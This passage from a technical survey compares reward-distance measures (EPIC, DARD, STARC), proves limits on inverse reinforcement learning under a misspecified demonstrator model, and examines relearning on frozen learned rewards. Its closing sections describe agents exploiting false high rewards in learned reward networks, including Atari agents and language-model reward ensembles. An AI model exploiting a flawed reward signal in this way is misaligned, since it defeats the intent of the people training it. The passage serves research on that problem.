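The simplest canonicalisation to compute, which the paper calls value-adjusted levelling, uses any fixed policy $\pi$:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'\sim T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$

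$V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under that policy. Shaping a reward with $\Phi$ lowers $V^\pi(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the potentials cancel. Averaging over the next states the environment produces removes S'-redistribution and any reward for impossible transitions. The result is the advantage of action $a$ over the policy's average behaviour in that state, and it no longer depends on the $s'$ on the left-hand side.

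In the two-state example from the EPIC calculations, the agent can move to x or y from either state, the discount factor is 0.5, and only the move from x to y earns 1. A policy that picks moves at random has $V(x)=0.75$ and $V(y)=0.25$. The canonical reward for moving from x to y is $1-0.75+0.5\times0.25=0.375$. The reward is −0.375 for staying in x, 0.125 for moving from y to x, and −0.125 for staying in y. EPIC gives the same values here because every transition is possible and the random policy samples them evenly.

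The altered reward, which also pays 1 for staying in y, has canonical values of −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Once each set is divided by its $L_2$ norm, the distance between the two sets is 1.05, twice the EPIC distance of 0.53.

STARC and EPIC give different distances if the agent loses control of its movements. Suppose a coin toss determines the next state whatever the agent does. Every policy then earns the same, so the distance between the two rewards should be 0. STARC gives 0 because both rewards have a canonical form of zero, while EPIC still gives 0.53.

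### The angle between two rewards

We can represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted number of times it makes each transition. Together, these points fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space and ranks policies by how far along it they lie.

If a change to the reward doesn't affect the ranking, it points out of the space the solid occupies, and canonicalisation discards it. With three states and two actions, a reward function has 18 numbers, but the solid is only three-dimensional. Canonicalisation reduces each reward to an arrow in those three dimensions, and only the arrow's direction matters.

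When the angle between two rewards is 0°, they rank every pair of policies the same way, and at 180° they reverse the order of every pair that isn't tied. At a small angle, a policy that is better under one reward can be worse under the other, but only by a little. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance stays within constant factors of this angle. When the norm and the distance are both $L_2$, an angle of $\theta$ between the canonical rewards gives a distance of $2\sin(\theta/2)$, so perpendicular rewards are 1.41 apart and opposite ones are 2 apart. The angle between the two rewards in the example is 63°.

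### Soundness and completeness

Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the expected returns under $R_1$ and $R_2$. Write $W$ for the range of returns under $R_1$, meaning the gap between the best and worst that any policy can get. Suppose a developer switches from a policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ because $\pi'$ does at least as well under $R_2$. A distance $d$ is sound if some constant $U$ limits the resulting loss under $R_1$, whatever the two rewards and the two policies are:

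$$J_1(\pi)-J_1(\pi')\;\le\;U\,W\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

The definition therefore limits the loss to a share of the range. In the two-state example, an agent that starts in x can get a return between 0 and 1.33, and optimising the altered reward lowers its return by 0.33, or 25% of the range. Unlike the original bound for EPIC, this bound covers any pair of policies.

Soundness guarantees that a small distance implies a small loss. A distance is complete if a large value always reflects a real disagreement about some policies. Formally, there must be a positive constant $L$ such that, for any two rewards, some switch of this kind, with $J_2(\pi')\ge J_2(\pi)$, causes a loss of at least $L$ times the range times the distance. The distance must also be zero when neither reward distinguishes any policies.

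Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete in environments with finitely many states and actions. The proof of soundness resembles the one for EPIC until the last step, which converts back to the original scale. That step works because the zero reward is the only reward in canonical form with a range of zero. The range is therefore a norm on canonical rewards, and any two norms on a finite-dimensional space differ by at most a constant factor.

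The proof of completeness uses the solid formed by the policies, which contains a small ball. Any slice through the centre of that ball has two opposite points with equal value under $R_2$. If the two rewards point in different directions, some slice has such a pair with different values under $R_1$, and the difference grows with the angle between the rewards.

Any two distances that are both sound and complete therefore differ by at most constant factors, so the paper presents STARC as essentially a complete answer to the problem. This is fair as a description of which rewards count as close, but the constants depend on the environment, and the theorem does not give their size. As a result, two STARC distances can rank the same learned rewards differently.

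### Why EPIC's regret bound does not make it sound

Skalse and colleagues extend EPIC's regret bound to all pairs of policies, but they also prove that EPIC is unsound in every environment. The two results are compatible because EPIC's bound is proportional to the size of the reward function, $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$, rather than to the range of returns, and the size can be huge even when the range is tiny.

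An agent has two states and two actions, left and right. Whichever action it takes, it has an equal chance of staying in its current state, for a reward of 10, or moving to the other state, for a reward of −10. Reward function A adds 1 for going left and subtracts 1 for going right, while reward function B does the reverse. The rewards for staying and moving average zero, so only the rewards for the actions affect the expected return. A and B therefore rank all policies in opposite order, and an agent trained on B gets the worst possible expected return under A.

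EPIC's canonicalisation leaves both reward functions unchanged because the average reward for leaving each state is already zero. Their correlation is $99/101$, and larger coin-toss rewards bring it closer to 1.

| Coin-toss payment | EPIC distance | Size of the reward | Size × distance | Regret as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 0.0995 | 10.05 | 1 | 100% |
| ±100 | 0.0100 | 100.005 | 1 | 100% |
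| ±1,000 | 0.0010 | 1,000.0005 | 1 | 100% |

The EPIC distance can get arbitrarily close to zero while the regret stays at its maximum. The regret bound still holds, but it never shrinks because the product in the fourth column doesn't. A STARC distance averages over the coin toss before comparing the two rewards, and so places them 2 apart, the maximum distance.

This example contains no impossible transitions, so better sampling would not help EPIC. The problem is that EPIC counts reward the agent can't influence as agreement between the two reward functions. EPIC isn't complete either, because Skalse and Abate's two reward functions that swap the values 1 and 0.5 have a positive EPIC distance but rank policies the same way in every environment.

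### The case against DARD

DARD has no regret bound, and Skalse and colleagues point out several oddities in its transformation. The fourth term depends on $s$ and $s'$ jointly, while a potential depends on a single state, so the transformed reward may not rank policies as the original does. Applying the transformation twice can also give a different result from applying it once.

They use an environment with three states to show that DARD isn't complete. The agent visits the states in a fixed cycle, whichever of two actions it takes. Two reward functions are both zero on every transition in the cycle. On the impossible transitions, one gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the reverse. The agent's actions change nothing, so the rewards are equivalent, but their DARD distance is positive. With uniform sampling and a discount factor of 0.9, the distance is 0.998,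 where the maximum is 1.

The example depends on how one defines DARD. Skalse and colleagues compare the transformed rewards on independently drawn states, so the comparison directly includes the impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues use a coverage distribution, which in their experiments came from transitions an agent had actually made. On those transitions, both transformed rewards in the cycle are zero, so the correlation is undefined.

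The criticism still holds despite this objection, as the cliff grid shows. Suppose a learned reward is correct except that it gives a million for jumping from the start to the goal. This error is harmless because the jump is impossible, but it changes how DARD transforms the reward for stepping right from the last square above the cliff to the square above the goal. A random action in the first square may send the agent over the cliff and back to the start, and a random action in the second may take it down to the goal. DARD's fourth term therefore includes the jump, with a probability of 1 in 16, which shifts the transformed reward for this step by about 60,000. That one value dominates the correlation over all 148 real moves, so the distance is about 0.7, as it is for unrelated rewards.

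### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. To get pairs at many distances, they moved from one reward to another in 16 equal steps. For each pair, they computed the regret of optimising each reward when the other is the true one, as a share of the range of possible returns, and averaged the two values. They then correlated this average with 223 measures, most of them distances that combine one canonicalisation with various norms. The table gives the correlations for five canonicalisations, and its last two columns give the best and worst choices of norm among the versions that normalise.

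| Canonicalisation | $L_2$ norms, as in EPIC | Best norms | Worst norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| Value-adjusted, without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| Value-adjusted levelling (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

With the usual $L_2$ norms, STARC tracks regret clearly better than EPIC or DARD. It is also much less sensitive to the choice of norm. But the results range from 0.707 to 0.873 among distances that are all sound and complete, which shows how much the unknown constants can matter.

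The best result comes from a distance that removes shaping but not S'-redistribution, so it isn't a STARC distance. Its norm weights each transition by its probability, so impossible transitions have no effect. The same kind of weighting, with $L_2$ norms, raises EPIC from 0.778 to 0.823 and DARD from 0.782 to 0.831. Much of STARC's advantage therefore seems to come from ignoring impossible transitions.

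The random rewards probably exaggerate that advantage. The researchers drew a separate random number for each combination of state, action and next state, and an action could lead to only about 5 of the 32 states. Most of each reward function was therefore noise on impossible transitions, which STARC removes and EPIC doesn't. The gap may be smaller in a task with a smooth reward. The test also covers only the regret of optimal policies, although soundness concerns all pairs of policies.

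### Estimating STARC in a continuous task

In larger environments, researchers have to estimate the value function and the averages from samples. Skalse and colleagues did this in Reacher, training a network to predict the returns of a random policy.

| Reward compared with the true one | Exact distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| The true reward plus a second, less important target | not given | 1.26 |
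| A random reward | about 1.41 | 1.38 |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but the shaped copy comes out 0.90 from the true reward (an angle of 53°) even though the two are equivalent. The paper suggests this is because the estimate adds up absolute values, so noise can only increase it. That doesn't explain why the reversed reward comes out too close. A likelier explanation is that separate errors in the two canonical rewards weaken the correlation between them, which pulls every estimate towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards.

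The estimates can rank candidate rewards in this task, but they can't certify a reward as correct. A developer who required a distance below 0.5 would have rejected a perfect reward. The guarantees also don't formally apply here, because the proofs assume finitely many states and actions.

Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that learning a value function is an iterative process that can take about as much computation as training a policy, which comparing rewards directly is meant to avoid. The objection has some force, though evaluating one fixed policy is usually easier than searching for the best one, and it avoids the risk that the search fails. DARD also takes a lot of computation. In Bouncing Balls, it sampled 64 actions in each state, so its fourth term averaged 4,096 rewards for every transition.

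### One environment or many

STARC is precise about one environment, but its distances can mislead when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate's two rewards for the slippery grid have a STARC distance of 0 there, even though they favour opposite directions when the floor is dry. EPIC does not average over the slips, so it gives them a positive distance even on the slippery grid.

Skalse and colleagues reply that a developer can compute STARC with the dynamics of the agent's deployment environment, and that sampling from those dynamics is enough. This is a good answer for a robot moving from a simulator to a known factory floor, but it helps less when nobody knows how conditions will change. In that case, a developer could compute STARC in several plausible environments and look at the largest distance, which would at least test the changes the developer anticipated.

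EPIC is the safer choice when it isn't known how the environment will change, but it can be too strict for learned rewards. It counts errors on every transition, including those that would remain impossible under any plausible change in the environment, where a network's values are nearly always wrong. A large EPIC distance is therefore hard to interpret. A small one can also mislead, as the coin-toss example shows, if the reward functions share large rewards that the agent can't control.

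STARC is the best supported of these distances for a fixed environment that a developer can sample from. An exact calculation would detect even a rare fault like the one in the Mirage reward, because soundness means the distance can't be near zero when the regret is large, unless the constant $U$ is enormous. An estimate from sampled transitions can miss the fault if none of the samples come near it.

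## How small errors about a demonstrator distort the inferred reward

To infer a reward from demonstrations, an IRL algorithm must assume something about how the demonstrator acts on that reward. This assumption is its behavioural model, a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The algorithm observes a policy $\pi$ and looks for a reward $\hat R$ with $f(\hat R)=\pi$. People don't follow any simple formula, so the model is always somewhat wrong. The observed policy is somewhat wrong too, because the algorithm estimates it from a limited number of demonstrations. Skalse and Abate (2024) ask in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* whether small errors in the model or the policy cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

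### Three models of a demonstrator

Most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models.

| Model | Assumed behaviour |
|---|---|
| Optimal | Takes only the best actions, with equal probability if several are tied |
| Boltzmann-rational | Takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | Maximises the discounted sum of reward plus $\alpha$ times the entropy (randomness) of its choices |

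$Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. A larger temperature parameter $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

The last two models look alike but can differ on which action is more likely. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between two rooms, the first with a single action worth 1 and the second with two actions worth 0.9 each. With no discounting and both parameters set to 1, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator enters the first room 52% of the time. A demonstrator who maximises causal entropy enters the second room 64% of the time, because having two equally good actions there adds $\ln 2\approx0.69$ to its value. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann-rationality will infer from this behaviour that the second room is better.

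### When a model is robust to being wrong

Let $f$ be the model that the algorithm assumes and $g$ the one that really produces the behaviour. Skalse and Abate call $f$ $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

1. If $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are at most $\epsilon$ apart.
2. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are at most $\epsilon$ apart.
3. $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can produce.
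4. $f$ and $g$ are different.

The first condition matters most. In it, $R_2$ is the true reward and $R_1$ is one the algorithm might infer from the resulting behaviour. The second condition excludes models that would be unreliable even if they were correct, and the third ensures that the observed behaviour is always possible under the algorithm's model.

The paper measures the difference between two rewards with a STARC distance, halved so that it runs from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 when the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when their rankings are opposite. An angle of $\theta$ between the canonical rewards gives a distance of $\sin(\theta/2)$, which is 0.5 at 60° and 0.71 at 90°.

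The optimal model fails the second condition for small $\epsilon$ in all but the simplest environments, because rewards that rank policies differently can have the same optimal policies. For the other two models, the paper proves that $f$ is robust to $g$ exactly when $g(R)=f(t(R))$ for some transformation $t$ that moves no reward by more than $\epsilon$. This means that $f$ is robust only if the demonstrator acts exactly as $f$ predicts for someone with a slightly different reward.

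This condition can fail without any sign in the data. The Boltzmann model can reproduce any policy that gives every action a positive probability, so the algorithm can find a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly even when the model is badly wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes this behavioural misspecification from statistical misspecification, in which the chosen class of functions can't represent the policy or its values. A larger network may fix statistical misspecification but not behavioural misspecification.

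### How a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the reward

A perturbation of size $\delta$ replaces $f$ with a model $g$ whose policies are at most $\delta$ from those of $f$. Skalse and Abate prove that $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to all such perturbations that meet the third condition if and only if rewards more than $\epsilon$ apart always produce policies more than $\delta$ apart.

For one direction, suppose rewards more than $\epsilon$ apart always produce policies more than $\delta$ apart, and the algorithm infers $R_1$ when the true reward is $R_2$. Then $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, which is within $\delta$ of $f(R_2)$, so $R_1$ and $R_2$ are at most $\epsilon$ apart. For the other direction, suppose two rewards more than $\epsilon$ apart produce policies within $\delta$ of each other. Let $g$ equal $f$ except that it swaps those two policies. Then $g$ is a perturbation of size $\delta$ that leads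 the algorithm to infer each of the two rewards when the other is true.

They then prove that no continuous behavioural model meets this requirement under the STARC distance, for any $\epsilon<1$ and any positive $\delta$. This covers the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. In a continuous model, a small enough change in the reward values changes the policy only slightly, but it can reverse the ranking of policies.

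The simplest case has one state and two actions, valued at +0.01 and −0.01, with $\beta=1$.

| | Action A | Action B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| Second reward | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.495 | 0.505 |

Reversing the preference moves each probability by only 0.01, but the distance between the rewards is 1, the maximum. An algorithm given 1,000 choices will infer the wrong preference about 38% of the time, even if its model is exactly right. It needs about 40,000 choices to reduce that error rate to 2%.

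How much this matters depends on why the probabilities are so close. If the demonstrator hardly cares which action it takes, reversing its preference lowers the reward by only 0.02 per choice. Under the STARC distance, this is still a total failure, because the distance measures the loss as a share of the range of possible returns. But values of +1 and −1 with $\beta=0.01$ produce the same probabilities. In that case the demonstrator has a strong preference but acts on it very unreliably, and reversing the preference is a serious error.

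The proof also covers reward functions with large values, so excluding those with small values does not remove the problem. Adding 5 to both rewards in the example gives 5.01 and 4.99, or 4.99 and 5.01 after the reversal. The action probabilities stay the same because adding a constant is a form of potential shaping. Any minimum size would have to apply to what remains after canonicalisation.

The size of the rewards also needs a limit. With three actions worth 20, 0 and −20, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta=1$ takes the second action about twice in a billion choices and the third almost never. Swapping the values of those two actions changes each probability by at most a few billionths, but the original and swapped rewards are 0.5 apart.

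### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

The next two theorems concern parameters that every standard model contains. If a model is unaffected by potential shaping, it is not $\epsilon$-robust to any error in the discount factor, however small, for any $\epsilon<0.5$. The only other requirement is that actions affect the next state somewhere in the environment. The same holds for errors in the transition probabilities if the model is unaffected by S'-redistribution. All three standard models have both properties. (The paper describes a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, although its formula puts perpendicular rewards at 0.71.)

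The first theorem holds because shaping done with one discount factor no longer cancels under another, as described earlier. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with three states. From $s_0$, the agent can go directly to $s_2$ or stop at $s_1$ on the way. Giving $s_1$ a potential of $x$ leaves the value of the longer route unchanged under discount factor $\gamma_1$, but changes it by $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\,x$ under $\gamma_2$. Even if the discount factors differ by only 0.001, $x=5{,}000$ shifts the value by 5. The theorem allows rewards of any size, so a large enough $x$ can always change the agent's choice.

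Small errors in the transition model cause the same problem. Suppose the model gives an action an equal chance of leading to either of two states, one with a reward of +50 and the other −50. The expected reward is 0, even if the two rewards are swapped. But if the true probability of reaching the first state is 51%, the expected reward is +1 with the original rewards and −1 with the swapped ones. With an error of 0.1 percentage points instead of 1, the rewards would have to be ±500 to produce the same result. The paper's more natural example is the slippery grid described earlier, where two rewards agree when the floor is slippery but favour opposite directions when it is dry.

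The figure of 0.5 comes from the triangle inequality. Comparing the true and learned rewards requires a discount factor, which can't match both the demonstrator's and the algorithm's if those differ. With whichever of the two it doesn't match, there are two rewards that produce identical behaviour but are opposites under the comparison. No single reward can be less than 0.5 from both.

This way of comparing rewards misses a case in which the error does no harm. Suppose a developer assumes the wrong discount factor when inferring the reward, then plans with that same discount factor in the same environment. Under the Boltzmann model, the action with the highest inferred value in each state is the one the demonstrator took most often, so the planned policy matches the demonstrator's usual choices. The error becomes harmful when the developer combines the learned reward with a different discount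 factor or transition model, including when they correct the discount factor without inferring the reward again.

### Why a wrong temperature is harmless

Behaviour in the Boltzmann model depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so an algorithm that assumes $\beta=1$ when the true value is 2 infers differences in value that are twice as large as the true ones. The learned reward is a scaled copy of the true one and ranks all policies correctly. An error in the weight $\alpha$ in the maximum causal entropy model likewise only rescales the learned reward.

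In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate prove that this is the only error either model tolerates if the learned reward must rank all policies correctly. The true temperature may depend on the reward function in any way, but it must be the same in every state. Suppose one action is worth 1 more than another in each of two states, but the demonstrator is careful in one state ($\beta=4$) and careless in the other ($\beta=1$). An algorithm that assumes $\beta=1$ throughout infers a difference of 4 in the first state and 1 in the second. It then overrates policies that make their mistakes where the demonstrator was careless.

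The learned reward in this example still has the right optimal policy. The longer paper shows more generally that the Boltzmann model identifies the optimal policy from any demonstrator who, in each state, gives every action nonzero probability and the best actions the highest probability, as long as the discount factor and transition model are right. This is a much weaker requirement than Boltzmann-rationality, and a reasonably competent person might often meet it, although the maximum causal entropy demonstrator in the two-room example doesn't.

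### Whether the worst case is likely

A single pair of rewards can make a model fail the definition of robustness, even if the algorithm would be accurate for nearly every other reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest a probabilistic version. The learned reward is within $\epsilon$ of the truth with at least 95% probability if some set of likely rewards contains the true reward with 95% probability, the algorithm chooses from that set whenever it can, and the model is $\epsilon$-robust on the set. The difficulty is choosing a set small enough to exclude the pairs that break robustness but large enough to contain the true reward.

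The longer paper examines how much such assumptions could help. The perturbation theorem relies on true rewards that leave the demonstrator almost indifferent, so an assumption about the true reward could rule out its counterexamples. The discount and dynamics theorems are harder to avoid this way. Whatever the true reward is, the rewards that produce the same behaviour include two that rank policies in almost opposite orders once the discount factor or dynamics change, so the true reward must be at a distance of about 0.5 or more from at least one of them. A preference for simple rewards will help when the true reward is simple, but it can't fix this for all true rewards.

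Limits on both the true and the learned reward are more promising. In the three-state example, suppose the two routes differ in value by 1 for the demonstrator and no reward may exceed 10 in size. If the assumed discount factor is off by 0.001, the learned value of the longer route is off by at most 0.01, which is too little to reverse the preference. Skalse and Abate expect such restrictions to leave their results largely unchanged, but this seems too pessimistic when a developer knows roughly how large the rewards are.

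Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They first show that, in any environment with continuous actions and for any dataset, a demonstrator can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still cause a huge error in the inferred reward. Their construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, and they consider such a change unlikely in practice.

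Their main result assumes that the reward has parameters $\theta$ that the data can identify, and that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in those parameters, with curvature at least $c$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy and $\tilde\pi$ is the policy that the assumed model predicts for the true reward. The average covers the states that the demonstrator visits.

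This is consistent with the perturbation theorem, as the two-action example shows. Let $\theta$ be the difference in value between the two actions. Reversing the preference changes $\theta$ from 0.02 to −0.02, a squared error of 0.0016. The KL divergence is about 0.0002 and $c$ is about 0.25, so the bound is also about 0.0016. Hong and colleagues count this as a tiny error because $\theta$ barely changed, while Skalse and Abate count it as the largest possible because the ranking reversed.

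Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence in terms of the error in the discount factor, but the constant is large. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.901, the bound is 0.8. For comparison, the divergence of a completely predictable choice from a random one among four actions is 1.4. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, the bound is 80, which is of little practical use.

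In their experiments, the errors were much smaller than in the worst case. In three gridworlds, simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In a game of landing a spacecraft, some demonstrators misjudged the engine's power and others were still learning to play. When the assumed policy was close to the actual one, the error in the inferred reward was small. The researchers also trained a policy to imitate ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The inferred reward improved as they moved the assumed model closer to this policy.

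Each experiment left only one number in the reward unknown, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. This allows little of the shaping and redistribution that the discount and dynamics theorems rely on. The experiments are therefore good evidence about tasks where designers know the form of the reward, but weak evidence about a neural network that can assign any reward to any transition. Skalse and Abate also object that the paper leaves open whether to expect strong concavity in typical cases.

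Larger mistakes about the demonstrator can seriously distort the inferred reward, even in simple environments. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference using the correct model of an irrational demonstrator with inference that always assumes Boltzmann-rationality. Assuming the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one gridworld, a short-sighted demonstrator goes to a nearby reward because it can't see a better one further away. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann-rationality infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

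### Demonstrators whose preferences change over time

All three standard models discount rewards exponentially, by a factor of $\gamma^t$ after $t$ steps. Evidence from the behavioural sciences suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with a factor such as $1/(1+t)$, describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the difference with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0.

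| Decision | Value of exercising | Value of going home |
|---|---|---|
| Before buying | $-1-16/2+30/3=1$ | 0 |
| After buying | $-16+30/2=-1$ | 0 |

The agent wants to buy the membership and exercise, but once it has bought the membership it would rather go home. An agent that doesn't foresee this will buy the membership and then go home. An algorithm that assumes optimal behaviour with exponential discounting, and is given that going home is worth 0, must infer that buying a membership is worth at least 0 in itself.

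The paper proves that, even with the right discount function, the behaviour of agents with non-exponential discounting generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy. This is a stronger negative result than those for the standard models, under which behaviour is at least enough to identify an optimal policy in the training environment when the models' assumptions are correct.

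Learning the behavioural model from data is another option, but it requires extra information. An agent that maximises $R$ and one that minimises $-R$ behave identically, so behaviour alone can't establish which reward the agent has. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses a separate dataset to learn how behaviour relates to reward, and assumes that the new demonstrations come from the same kind of demonstrator. A model trained on one group of people could therefore be wrong for another.

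### What more data and more environments can fix

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, when the model is correct and rewards are linear in known features, the squared error in the parameters falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The result weights each direction of error by how strongly it affects behaviour, so it doesn't bound errors that have no effect on behaviour.

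More data can also correct for some wrong assumptions. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies inference from a demonstrator who is still learning which of several options gives the highest reward. When the algorithm assumed the wrong initial uncertainty for one option, its errors were largest early on and generally shrank over 2,000 rounds. When it used the wrong formula for turning the demonstrator's estimates into choices, an error remained even though it had the exact choice probabilities.

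*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for learning rewards that transfer to new dynamics. The algorithm first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn, then collects more wherever they would give the most information about parts of the reward that affect behaviour and are still uncertain. The loss from using the learned reward in any of these environments falls roughly as $1/n$, and in experiments the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

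These guarantees assume a bounded reward that is linear in known features, so they restrict the set of rewards much as Skalse and Abate suggest. They also limit the absolute loss rather than the loss as a share of the possible range, so mistakes about a nearly indifferent expert add little to it. If the expert isn't optimal in the assumed sense, the guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. However, the algorithm has to know each environment's dynamics, so demonstrations from several environments reduce the ambiguity but don't protect against a wrong transition model.

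## Training a new policy from scratch on a frozen learned reward

In the method of Christiano and colleagues, a policy and a reward network train together, so the network only has to be accurate for the policy's current behaviour. McKinney and colleagues call this policy the sampler because it also produces the clips that people compare. Those clips show clumsy attempts early in training, but as the sampler improves, most new ones show skilled behaviour. By the end, the network may assign badly wrong rewards to beginners' mistakes or to places the sampler no longer visits, and the sampler's performance would not reveal these errors.

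To find such errors, a researcher can freeze the finished reward network, train a new policy on it from random starting parameters, and measure that policy's true return. McKinney and colleagues call the new policy a relearner. It starts out as unskilled as the sampler did, but it learns from the final network, whereas the sampler started with an earlier version. Freezing the network also removes a safeguard. When the sampler pursues a falsely high reward, people see the resulting behaviour in the next clips and mark it down, which improves the network. A relearner that finds the same false reward can exploit it indefinitely because the network no longer changes.

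A developer who needs only one policy for one environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward network. McKinney and colleagues argue that this amounts to learning a policy, with the reward network as a training aid. The reward must be sound if the developer wants to reuse it, for example with a better algorithm or a different kind of policy network.

### An early test on Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran this test on nine games. Their system combined preferences with human demonstrations. In most experiments, a program replaced the human rater and chose the clip with the higher game score. After collecting 6,800 comparisons per game, they froze the reward network from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it.

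The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward networks, even though having a finished reward from its first step should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score fell, so the agent was optimising successfully and the reward was at fault. Choosing the best run should have favoured the frozen reward, which makes the failures more convincing.

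Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation of the learned reward only when they froze it. While comparisons continued, the game score sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose. They conclude that a person who keeps giving feedback can effectively prevent exploitation in these games. This feedback protects the policy trained alongside the reward model, but it doesn't make the final reward safe for training a new policy.

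### More training for the sampler, worse relearners

McKinney and colleagues studied what makes relearning more or less likely to fail, which the Atari test had not examined. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large control signals. A simulated rater compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips, choosing according to the Bradley-Terry model applied to the true reward. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward.

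Samplers with larger budgets earned higher true returns, but the relearners trained on their rewards earned lower ones. Ranking the settings by sampler return would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

The comparisons came in 50 rounds, and between rounds the sampler trained for 160,000 steps with the largest budget and 20,000 with the smallest. With the largest budget, it presumably ran fast after only a few rounds, so most of the 2,000 comparisons would have been between two clips of fast running. In an example run with that budget, the clips clustered at high true rewards, while those from a run with the smallest budget were spread more evenly. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the reward network overfits to fast running because it is trained on few clips from the stages between poor and good running. It would then be a poor guide for a random policy, which has to pass through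 those stages.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly. A direct test would take the data from a long-trained sampler, add comparisons of slow clips, and check whether the relearners recover. It is also unclear how the relearners failed. They may have found false high rewards, as the Atari agents did, or the learned reward may have been too flat around beginners' behaviour to learn from. The relearners' returns under the learned reward would help distinguish these cases, but the paper plots only their true returns.

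The effect did not appear in a 10×10 gridworld, where the agent starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the bottom right one. As the sampler's budget grew, the relearners' returns rose and then levelled off slightly above the samplers'. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small task the sampler either finds the best policy for the current reward in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails altogether. In either case, a gradual decline like the one in HalfCheetah is unlikely.

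### False rewards in a rarely visited room

A second gridworld, with 20×20 squares, shows more clearly how relearning fails. A wall with a narrow gap divides it into an inside room and an outside room. The agent earns reward for staying inside. The researchers computed each relearner's policy directly from the learned reward instead of training it by trial and error, so a failure to optimise can't explain a bad result.

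In the 20 runs with a single reward network, some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, but almost as many did substantially worse and earned close to nothing. The researchers then trained five networks on resampled versions of the comparisons, normalised their outputs and used the average as the reward. With this ensemble, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network or five.

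The difference comes from the outside room, where the samplers spend little time. The network's input is a list with one entry per square, so each square has its own weights in the first layer. If a square appears in no comparison, training never changes its weights, so the network's output there depends largely on their random starting values.

Even one false reward can attract a relearner. Suppose the best inside square scores 2 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, as in the experiment. Staying there forever is worth 200. An outside square that scores 2.5 is worth 250 to an agent already on it, and still about 204 to an agent 20 steps away, even if the trip earns nothing. If the outputs for 200 unvisited squares are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one exceeds 2.5 is 71%. Averaging five networks with independent errors reduces the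 standard deviation to 0.45 and the chance to less than 1 in 100,000.

That calculation depends on the errors being independent, which is a reasonable assumption for small networks with separate random starting weights but a poor one for language-model ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues found that several kinds of exploitation persisted in such ensembles even when the members came from different pretraining runs.

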